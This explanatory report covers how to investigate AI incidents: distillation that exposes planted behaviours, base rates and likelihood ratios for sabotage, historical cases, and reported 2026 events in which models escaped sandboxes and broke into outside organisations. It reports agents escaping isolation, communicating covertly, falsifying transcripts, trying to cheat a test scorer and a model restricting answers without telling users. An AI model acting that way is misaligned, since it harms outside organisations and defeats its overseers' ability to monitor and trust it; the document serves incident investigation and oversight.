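Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, made some planted behaviours easier to detect by training copies of the affected models. For each of 14 *AuditBench* models, they trained a copy on the original's answers, starting from the same underlying model. An auditing model then read three of the copy's answers to questions about itself and tried to name the planted behaviour. It got at least the topic right in 78% of attempts, compared with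 38% for the originals. The copies apparently picked up the behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. In a few cases the copies revealed more early in training than later, so an investigator should test the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final copy.

As a control, Prasanna and colleagues also trained a copy from a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the copy's answers matched the behaviour, but for the other two, up to 16.5% did. When pressed to name a goal, the clean copy often gave a made-up one, such as keeping users engaged. The goal a model names under questioning is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted it, unless investigators have put the same questions to a clean model and got different answers.

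### From the behaviour to a person

In these experiments the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew its source. In a real case, an audit might show that a model favours one country, and the training records might trace this to a folder of documents. The folder's owner may have written the documents, bought them from a contractor or copied them from a website where a stranger had posted them. A colleague may also have added them using the owner's password. Or nobody may have intended the bias, since ordinary training can produce strange behaviour, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery.

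*UTrace* (2024) covers research on tracing an attack to its source as well as to the harmful examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* traces attacks to their source in federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send in their updates. The method works because the server stores intermediate models and each participant's updates during training. It identifies a participant, but somebody else may have controlled that participant's machine. An AI company could keep similar records of who added and approved each training file, but these would also lead only to an account. Investigators would need login, device and building records to connect the account to a person.

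### The sandbox transfer

In the invented example, investigators would first ask the operator of the outside server whether the data arrived, because someone could have faked the log entry. Suppose it did arrive, and the corrected clocks still show the transfer happening forty minutes after the configuration change. The investigators would then rebuild the sandbox on an isolated machine, with a dummy server in place of the real one, and run the same agent on the same inputs 100 times under each configuration.

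Suppose the agent attempts the transfer in about 90 runs under either configuration, and the old configuration blocks it every time. In that case, the configuration change let the data out, but something else made the agent try to send it. To find the cause, investigators can remove parts of the agent's input, half at a time if there are many. If deleting a particular web page stops the attempts, the page probably contained planted instructions. If deleting one line of the task stops them, whoever wrote that line asked for the transfer, perhaps as part of a test. If no deletion stops them, investigators can test earlier versions of the model to find the update that introduced the behaviour. If there have been 16 updates since the last version that behaved properly, they need four tests, each halving the number of updates left to check.

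If the agent instead attempts the transfer only under the new configuration, the change affected what the agent did as well as what it could reach. The settings may show how. For example, someone may have replaced the internal address for routine test reports with an outside one, possibly by mistake.

The investigators would still have to find out who made the change. The login records might show that the engineer's account connected from a laptop the company had no record of, hours after she badged out. Someone else would then be the more likely suspect, although she could own a second laptop. If the change came from her usual laptop while she was at her desk, she very probably made it, and the company would have to work out whether she intended the data to leave the company.

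## Weighing sabotage against error and model misbehaviour

To decide whether the engineer in the invented example meant the data to leave, investigators have to judge how likely sabotage is compared with an honest mistake or misbehaviour by the agent. They can easily settle on the explanation that fits the first clue and then notice only what supports it. To avoid this, they can start from how often each kind of cause occurs and adjust those estimates with each new clue.

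### How common each cause is

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which frontier models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping sandboxes or hijacking websites. The figure comes from unnamed sources and includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the events are not known to have caused harm.

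The total is believable because developers run so many tests. In one set of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, although Anthropic stressed that the tasks were impossible to solve from inside the sandbox. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Proven sabotage of AI work is rare by comparison. The public record contains only a few cases, such as Tian Keyu's interference at ByteDance.

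The number of known cases of both sabotage and model misbehaviour depends on how hard people look for them. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, as saying that Anthropic found break-ins by its models "because they started looking for them". No developer seems to have published a search of similar size for tampering by its own staff. Sabotage may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest, though it is probably still far rarer than misbehaviour by models.

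The right base rate also depends on which events an investigator compares. Suppose developers record 20,000 events in a year, ten of them staged. Staged events are then 0.05% of the total. But people who stage an incident usually want it to be seen. If 500 of the events become public, including all ten staged ones, staged events are 2% of the public total, a share 40 times as large.

### One contractor's mistake

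Between 30 July and 5 August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations during security tests. All three had used the same contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Someone who didn't know about the shared contractor might have suspected a coordinated attack, because three competitors had reported the same failure within a week.

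The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers believed the name was available, and that the model targeted the real site in only a handful of runs. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

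The disclosures came close together because one search led to another. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta's disclosure followed within a week. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

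The break-ins were spread over months. Anthropic dated the earliest of its three to April and later found another from January. An investigator looking for coordination should therefore compare the dates of the break-ins, because the announcement dates show only when people searched.

The misconfiguration meets the standard for "proven" because Irregular and its clients agree about it even though each would prefer the other to take the blame. None of them has suggested that anyone left the connection open on purpose.

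A shared cause can also lead people to treat separate incidents as one. Irregular argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same root cause can still be separate. He also noticed that Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: an oversight, a match too obscure to find, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after the test is built. These explanations call for different remedies.

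ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* said that every incident revealed so far involved Irregular's test environment. That was wrong, since OpenAI had stated that the Hugging Face incident was separate. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access.

Anthropic settled too early on one cause. In July it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models (the harness is the software that runs the test). In September, after a wider search covering about 481 million transcripts, it revised this view and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation while it uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Researchers edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer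 that the internet was real, then reran the model from points in that transcript. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a way that suited its task.

That did not make the July explanation false. The models could not have reached those organisations if the connection had been closed, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found the connection open. Investigators should therefore check whether each possible cause contributed, instead of choosing only one.

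### From clues to a probability

A clue supports sabotage only if it is more probable under sabotage than under the other explanations. The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable it is. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose saboteurs, whether insiders or outsiders, cause 1% of incidents like the sandbox transfer. Investigators then learn that somebody switched off the alert for outgoing transfers just before the configuration change. Suppose this happens in 60% of sabotage cases and 3% of the others, for example because engineers sometimes silence alerts during maintenance. The likelihood ratio is 20. Among 10,000 incidents, somebody would have switched off the alert in 60 of the 100 sabotage cases and 297 of the other 9,900. The probability of sabotage therefore rises from 1% to 60 out of 357, or about 17%.

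A clue that is 20 times more likely in sabotage cases than in innocent ones still leaves sabotage improbable. Innocent cases are so much more common that even the small share of them with the clue outnumbers the sabotage cases.

Next, the company that hosts the outside server reports that somebody rented it the day before under a false name. Suppose this is 10 times likelier under sabotage and independent of the first clue. The calculation is simplest with odds, where 1% is 1 to 99:

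odds after a clue = odds before it × likelihood ratio

1:99 × 20 = 20:99, or about 17%
20:99 × 10 = 200:99, or about 67%

Clues can also lower the probability of sabotage. If the host had instead reported that the server had been receiving the company's test reports for two years, and this were ten times as likely without sabotage as with it, the odds of sabotage would fall to 2:99, or about 2%.

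The result depends heavily on the prior. If both clues point to sabotage, a prior of 0.1% gives a probability of sabotage of about 17%, and a prior of 5% gives about 91%. Since nobody knows the true base rate, investigators should report the range. They can often improve the ratios by checking ordinary records, such as how often engineers silence that alert on normal nights. It also helps to write down the estimates before anyone knows whom a clue will implicate.

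Ruling out an innocent explanation can sharply raise the probability of sabotage, even without new evidence of a saboteur. Suppose half of the 9,900 other cases are honest errors, with the alert off in 5% of them, and half are misbehaviour by the model, with the alert off in 1%. These average to the 3% used above. If investigators rule out honest error after the first clue, the probability of sabotage rises from 17% to about 55%, but the increase is justified only if they were right to rule it out.

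### Clues that count for less than they seem

Two clues from the same log are seldom independent. Suppose the log shows that the alert was off and that the configuration change had no approval ticket. On its own, a missing ticket might be 10 times more likely under sabotage than under an innocent explanation. But perhaps the company has a maintenance script that silences alerts and skips tickets, so half of the innocent cases with a silenced alert also lack a ticket. If 90% of the sabotage cases with a silenced alert lack one, the missing ticket is only 1.8 times more likely under sabotage. It then raises the probability of sabotage from 17% to about 27%, whereas multiplying the odds by 10 would have given 67%. Both entries could also be false if someone forged the log.

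A clue that someone could easily plant to frame another person has a different weakness. Suppose investigators find a note in the engineer's account threatening to ruin the project. An innocent engineer would almost never write one, but someone using her account to frame her would have a good reason to. If there is a 5% chance that an innocent engineer would have such a note planted in her account, the note can be at most 20 times as likely if she is guilty as if she is innocent (1 divided by 0.05). That limit holds even if an innocent engineer would write the note herself only once in a million cases. The note may not help investigators at all in deciding whether the engineer or someone framing her was responsible.

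A model's confession needs the same test. In November 2026 several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects, partly because it had admitted doing so when they confronted it. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* reported the reply of Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, that a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whatever it did. If so, an innocent model is about as likely to apologise as a guilty one, and the apology's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

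Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) adds that the gap found in one experiment shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after Xinya Du corrected it. The accusation remains disputed. Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage anything and blamed some of the behaviour on excessive caution. However, it had admitted in June that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, had restricted some answers for two days without telling users. That admission is a fair reason for a higher prior on hidden interference, but it doesn't make the apologies any more informative.

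### The USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989 an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors, including Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the gun that exploded. That September the US Navy concluded that Hartwig had most probably set off the explosion deliberately with an improvised device.

The Navy's clues included a life insurance policy that named a shipmate, an FBI psychological profile, and chemical traces on the shell that might have come from the device. An investigator has to ask how often each clue would turn up after an accident, however suspicious it seems next to 47 deaths. Many sailors have insurance, for example. The profilers knew what the Navy suspected and worked largely from material it had supplied, so the profile was hardly independent evidence.

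Congress asked Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, for a second opinion on the physical evidence. Sandia found that the traces could have come from ordinary sources in a gun turret, such as cleaning fluids and seawater. The traces therefore had a likelihood ratio near 1 and were no longer a reason to believe there had been a device, though Sandia could not prove that there had been none.

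The Navy had also relied on elimination, ruling out an accident because its tests had not made the powder ignite by accident. Sandia noticed that the crew's ramming machine had pushed the powder bags about two feet too far into the gun, and calculated that a fast, hard push could crush loose pellets and set off the powder. In May 1990 Navy engineers tested this by dropping weighted bags of powder, and the powder exploded on the eighteenth drop.

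The seventeen clean drops before it had proved little, because a rare failure may not show up in a run of tests. Tests done under the wrong conditions prove even less, no matter how many there are.

In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, said there was no clear and convincing proof against Hartwig and apologised to his family. The Navy said it could not determine the exact cause, while Sandia thought the hard ramming was a probable cause. The accusation is disputed rather than disproved, because nobody can exclude a device that left no recognisable trace. But once the evidence from the traces and the argument by elimination had failed, very little evidence remained to raise the probability of sabotage above its low base rate.

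### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released a gas cloud that killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the American company whose Indian subsidiary owned the plant, maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a water hose to the tank.

Ashok Kalelkar of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little set out the company's case in 1988. After the leak, a supervisor had found a pressure gauge missing from the tank and a running hose nearby. Somebody had also altered the plant's logs. In the main rival explanation, workers had washed out pipes without inserting a metal plate to block the flow, and water had leaked through valves into the tank. Kalelkar argued that this was physically implausible because a closed valve stood in the way and a section of pipe was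 dry when it was opened later.

If the witnesses were right, the gauge and the hose are real support for Union Carbide's sabotage claim, since washing the pipes would not remove a gauge. The altered logs are much weaker evidence. Workers on a shift that ended in mass death would fear blame whoever had let the water in, and Kalelkar himself thought they had been covering up a late attempt to save the situation. The company paid for the study and faced enormous claims, so it had a strong motive to find a saboteur, though it did not publicly name one. It said that Indian officials had kept it from interviewing workers for about a year, which would excuse some of the gaps that remain in its evidence.

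Indian investigators rejected the sabotage account, and it remains disputed. Even if it is true, it explains only how the water got into the tank. The tank's refrigeration was off, the flare tower that should have burned escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise enough of the gas. If those defences had worked, one person with a hose could not have killed thousands, so management would still have had to explain most of the same failures even if sabotage had been proved. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers and staff of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

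### Olympic Destroyer

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, malicious software disabled the Wi-Fi and took down the official website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. Security companies soon found that parts of the program, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, looked like work by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Other parts resembled tools linked to China or Russia.

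The most striking clue was a small block of data that a programming tool leaves in a finished file. It exactly matched one from an earlier Lazarus program. Such a match would be extremely unlikely by coincidence, so an analyst who considered only two explanations, Lazarus or coincidence, would have been almost certain that Lazarus was responsible.

Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky compared the block with the rest of the file and found that the block described an older programming tool than the one that had produced the code. Lazarus had no obvious reason to create that mismatch, but someone trying to blame Lazarus might have copied the block and missed the inconsistency. Kaspersky concluded in March 2018 that the block was a forgery. The false clue is proven, because other analysts could examine the same file.

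In this case the easily faked clue pointed to the wrong group, and a detail the forger had apparently overlooked exposed the forgery. Such details deserve more weight because a forger has to know about them before planting or correcting them. They can still mislead, since a very careful attacker could leave an inconsistency on purpose to make a true clue look forged.

In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one, and the British government also blamed Russia. Russia has denied involvement. No court has tried the officers, so the charges remain unproven, although investigators had access to much more than the file.

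### MeetingTV

MeetingTV, a videoconferencing start-up, says that a security report mistakenly tied it to espionage. On 30 December 2025, the security firm Koi published research on a Chinese hacking operation and listed a MeetingTV domain as part of the operation's infrastructure. Security vendors then blocked the company's services. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) says the blocking began on 31 December, based on MeetingTV's allegation.

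Koi removed the domain on 12 February. It said that the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that it had no evidence of a connection to the hackers. A domain can appear in malicious code for innocent reasons, so its presence was a weak clue. The link is now effectively disproved, since Koi published it and has withdrawn it.

The correction spread less widely than the accusation. In Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, said that there are "hundreds of lists" and that most vendors he contacted either did not reply or would not unblock the domains. By early June some vendors had begun to soften their ratings.

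If the vendors all relied on Koi's report, a hundred blocklists that include MeetingTV amount to a single, mistaken warning. An outsider might take them for a hundred independent ones. Koi disputes that it caused all the blocking, and points to earlier complaints about the platform and to a report by another security firm, Proofpoint. Robertson says his company quickly resolved the dispute with Proofpoint. Settling the matter would require asking each vendor when and why it blocked the domain.

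MeetingTV sued in March 2026 and later added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi. It alleges that AI tools invented the link. Among other things, it argues that a browser extension central to the report is missing from the report's list of identifiers. That is consistent with an AI error, but a tired analyst could also have left it out. Axios found no direct evidence in the court filings that AI had produced the mistake, and nothing public suggests that Koi meant to harm MeetingTV. MeetingTV may be right that Koi had too little evidence to blame it, but its evidence about how the error arose is also fairly thin.

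### Deciding whether to pause

A company can't wait for a settled cause before deciding whether to keep running the system. For that decision, the main question is how likely further harm is, whoever caused the first incident. A simple rule is to pause when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability of a real hazard, L is the loss that a pause would avert if there is one, and C is the cost of pausing. If L is $200 million and C is $10 million, the company should pause if p is above 5%, because 10 divided by 200 is 0.05.

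In the invented example, the two clues raised the probability of sabotage to about 67%. Suppose the chance of a real hazard is 60% if nobody tampered and 30% if somebody did. Then p, the overall chance of a real hazard, is about 40%, and the expected loss from carrying on is about $80 million. If investigators then prove sabotage, p falls to 30% and the expected loss to $60 million, which is still six times the cost of a pause.

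Proof of sabotage does not reduce p to zero, because a system that an insider can turn harmful has a real weakness. If one account could open the sandbox without review, another insider could use the same route, as could a thief with a stolen password or an engineer by mistake. The agent may also send data again whenever it finds a way out. Dismissing the culprit removes one person who might exploit the weakness but does not fix it. The company can lower p by closing the route and testing the repair, and it can restart once p is below the threshold.

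L is hard to estimate, but the decision may not need a precise figure. If L is between $50 million and $1 billion, the threshold is between 1% and 20%. A p of 30% is above that whole range, so the company should pause wherever L falls within it. L should also include losses to outsiders. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. A developer that counted only its own losses would have left out those organisations' losses and might have decided that a pause was not worthwhile.

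Anthropic's response in July 2026 is a good example of acting before knowing the cause. The company stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting internet access. It identified the three incidents the next day and was still revising its explanation in September. The pause caused fairly little disruption because it covered only one kind of test.

A pause also has to take effect when someone orders it. When an OpenAI training run got around its network filters on 20 September, a human acknowledged the alert within minutes, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. A company that assumes its switch will work may overestimate the losses a pause would prevent.

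### Whether pausing rewards framers

Someone who stages incidents can exploit a predictable rule for responding to them. If a convincing scare reliably causes a pause that costs a developer $10 million, a rival who wants to delay the developer can do so for the price of staging an incident, and can do it again after the restart. Proof that the incident was staged would come too late to recover the lost time.

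How serious this is depends on what the framer did. If he exploited a real hole in the sandbox, the company gets something for its $10 million, because it can repair the hole before anybody does worse. If he faked a screenshot of a transfer that never happened, the pause protects nobody, but a company with good records can often expose a crude fake quickly, which brings p below the threshold. The company can start with a short, narrow pause, such as suspending the one agent, and extend it only if the original records support the claim.

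A smaller pause also gives a framer less to gain, but it lowers C and therefore the threshold for pausing. If C is $1 million, the company should pause when p exceeds 0.5%, so it will stop for more false alarms. Many short interruptions may still do less damage than an occasional shutdown of the whole programme.

The company can add to C the expected cost of encouraging further attempts. Suppose it expects that giving way once will bring three more staged incidents, each costing $10 million. The total cost of pausing is then $40 million, and the threshold rises to 20%. In the invented example, where p is 30% even after proof of sabotage, the company should still pause. If p were 10%, the added cost would change the decision, so the objection matters in closer cases.

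A policy of not pausing when sabotage seems likely would create a worse incentive. Any developer with a dangerous system could keep it running by blaming a saboteur, and managers who wanted to avoid the delay would often be the ones deciding whether to believe the claim. The policy might even help someone who staged an incident to frame the system. If the weakness he exposed caused a real incident while the system was still running, he would no longer need to fake anything.

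## Independent investigation and disclosure while the cause is disputed

A company that would lose money from a pause should not be the only judge of what caused an incident. Outsiders have good reason to doubt its account, but they seldom have the records to check it. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine some of its records during its own inquiry.

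### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to speak publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It said that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It also said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which language model the agents ran on. By then the company had analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

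On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models had found a previously unknown flaw in the only software connecting their sandbox to the outside, and used it to reach the internet.

OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI had noticed only after someone notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dated the company's first security alert to 19 July and its discovery of the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six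 days. OpenAI also admitted, as its first statement had not, that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and that the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

### Exaggerated or invented?

Sceptics claimed either that OpenAI used a real break-in for publicity or that the break-in never happened, and press coverage sometimes conflated the two claims.

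Most of the named critics made only the first claim. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", but he thought the real story was reckless testing. Heather Ceylan, security chief at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because both companies came out of it looking good. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that talk of a model "going rogue" takes the blame off the people who ran the experiment. John Thickstun of Cornell called the affair primarily a public-relations story, but he told the Hindustan Times that people can use language models to break into systems "as we see here".

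These critics do not all fault OpenAI for the same thing. The National reported that Timnit Gebru wrote on LinkedIn that the company had underplayed the incident by calling it a partnership, when Hugging Face had in fact caught an attacker and then found out it was OpenAI. Thickstun thought OpenAI was advertising its power. They could both be right, since a company can boast about what its models can do while saying little about who failed to monitor them.

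Wilkins (2026) came closer to the second claim in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, writing that it remained to be seen whether the story "stands up to scrutiny". Dir.bg's *OpenAI може нарочно да са преувеличили историята*, a Bulgarian summary of that article, gives two of the reasons for doubt: a real attack should have brought in the American authorities, and a Pentagon contractor like OpenAI should have had security good enough to prevent one. Neither reason is strong. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and the FBI declined to comment to The National, as one would expect whether or not it was investigating. A company can also protect its customers' data well while running a poorly secured test environment.

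Some people on social media were blunter. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who called the story "basically a marketing pitch", which could mean that OpenAI invented the attack or that it was boasting about a real one. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous", but found it more plausible that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities.

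### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report, which they had not seen.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal anything. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information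 from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

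The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than anyone could check properly. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which led one summary to leave unclear that an action was malicious. The researchers said they could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

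### What the evidence tests

The best evidence that the break-in happened is Hugging Face's statement of 16 July, because it came before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. The attacker was still unknown when Axios covered the intrusion on 20 July in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing breach of its own systems and report it to the authorities. Its later statements are weaker evidence, because by then OpenAI had given it access to a restricted security programme and Hugging Face's chief executive had supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's announcement.

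The two companies' records also agree on the date the attacker was cut off, where a mistake would be easy to spot. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face's detailed reconstruction puts the attacker's last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut off network access. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's transcripts supported a cut-off on that date.

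The quantity of OpenAI's material is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with good language models can produce text easily. It would be harder to make 1,300 invented transcripts consistent with 70,000 invented messages. To check how complete their data was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. But OpenAI had supplied both sets of data, so the match with Hugging Face's records is stronger evidence.

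For the incident to be a hoax, either Hugging Face must have made a false report to law enforcement, or OpenAI must have deceived Hugging Face by actually breaking in, in which case the break-in was real. This disproves the claim that the companies invented the event.

The charge of exaggeration is still disputed. The outside researchers corrected part of OpenAI's story, although they did not set out to judge its publicity. On 21 July OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The researchers concluded that the agents had mainly been looking for information about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. OpenAI later said the agents were trying to get past a check that its version of the test did not include, so the attack would not have raised their scores. The models therefore seem capable and persistent, but not very shrewd.

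Hugging Face's statement that it found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts is also untested. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* noted that the finding rested on the company's own investigation. Hugging Face's users would be alarmed if it were wrong, so it deserves a separate outside check.

The investigation is least informative about whether a person at OpenAI helped the agents, deliberately or otherwise. The researchers saw the agents' instructions, which limited them to exploiting their target through one specified weakness. This is decent evidence that nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model, so the researchers could not test whether the same instructions would produce the same behaviour again, nor did they study how training had produced that behaviour. An investigator looking for an insider would also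 want to know who launched each run, who changed the sandbox's settings and who approved the restart on 7 July. None of the critics above accuses an employee of staging the attack, and nothing in the researchers' report suggests it, but the researchers were not asked to look for it.

By then, OpenAI had wiped the agents' earlier messages while rebuilding the affected software in early July to repair a security flaw. The researchers had to take OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps from the days before the wipe.

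### Was the access too narrow?

Critics thought OpenAI had kept too much control for the investigation to be called independent. By OpenAI's own account, agents misused its systems from May until 19 July, but the agreed investigation period covered less than three weeks of that, and nearly all the transcripts came from its final week. The three investigators had only six days. To read the evidence, they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack, which would be a serious mistake if such models were willing to protect one another. OpenAI could also refuse to invite them next time if it disliked what they wrote.

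Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the last of these pressures. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. The researchers say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting and negotiations over redactions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI also suggested changes of emphasis and tone, and they accepted some of them. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the report's figures than its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

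The researchers accepted the terms mainly because early access is valuable even when it is limited. OpenAI first offered them two days. It invited them back after they raised questions about the data in their first draft, and again after they noted in their second that the data was incomplete. OpenAI had earlier provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search. If the researchers had refused the original offer, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's version.

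The researchers also negotiated a statement at the top of the report saying that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the researchers could have changed that statement, and readers would have known that something was missing. This safeguard doesn't cover evidence that the researchers never saw.

METR had asked for much more the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its proposals. METR wanted developers to keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview staff and search the training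 data for earlier examples. They might also remove parts of the training data and retrain to find the cause of the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

The work at OpenAI amounts to that narrower first step. Whether it was a good bargain depends partly on whether a fuller investigation follows.

### The powers of a crash investigator

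The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, can enter the site, take wreckage, copy records and compel witnesses to testify without having to negotiate for access. The NTSB chooses its own questions, and an airline can't shorten the period under investigation or veto the report.

The NTSB still needs the companies' knowledge, so it lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as "parties", and their engineers help collect facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the parties don't write the analysis, though they may submit their own proposed findings. A similar rule would have allowed OpenAI's engineers to explain their systems without giving the company a say over emphasis and tone. It would also be better than an inquiry in which an organisation judges itself, like the US Navy's into the USS Iowa.

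Trade secrets need not prevent disclosure. OpenAI limited the researchers to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The NTSB also protects trade secrets, but it makes the final decision itself instead of leaving it to the owner. It can publish them when safety requires it, after the owner has had a chance to object.

The board can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. It issues recommendations, and courts can't admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That gives a company less reason to dispute the wording of a report.

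Under American law, the FBI takes over as lead investigator of a crash, with the NTSB assisting, if the attorney general consults the NTSB's chair and finds reasonable signs that an intentional criminal act may have caused it. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, many investigators at first suspected a bomb or a missile. The FBI ran a criminal inquiry for sixteen months alongside the NTSB's technical one and found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. The two agencies often clashed over the evidence, but the engineers kept investigating a possible accident while the FBI looked for a culprit. An AI company that suspects an insider should likewise investigate sabotage and accident at the same time.

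No body in the United States has comparable powers over AI incidents. Until one does, a developer can get some of the benefit by signing an agreement with outside investigators before anything goes wrong, when neither side knows what the developer might later want to hide. The agreement could set out the investigators' access, their right to publish and the narrow grounds for redaction.

### What to publish before the cause is known

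Companies often wait to speak until they understand what happened. OpenAI promised a full technical report "in the coming weeks" and took five weeks to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July, when AI executives were calling for more details, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, while OpenAI's own update had seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026).

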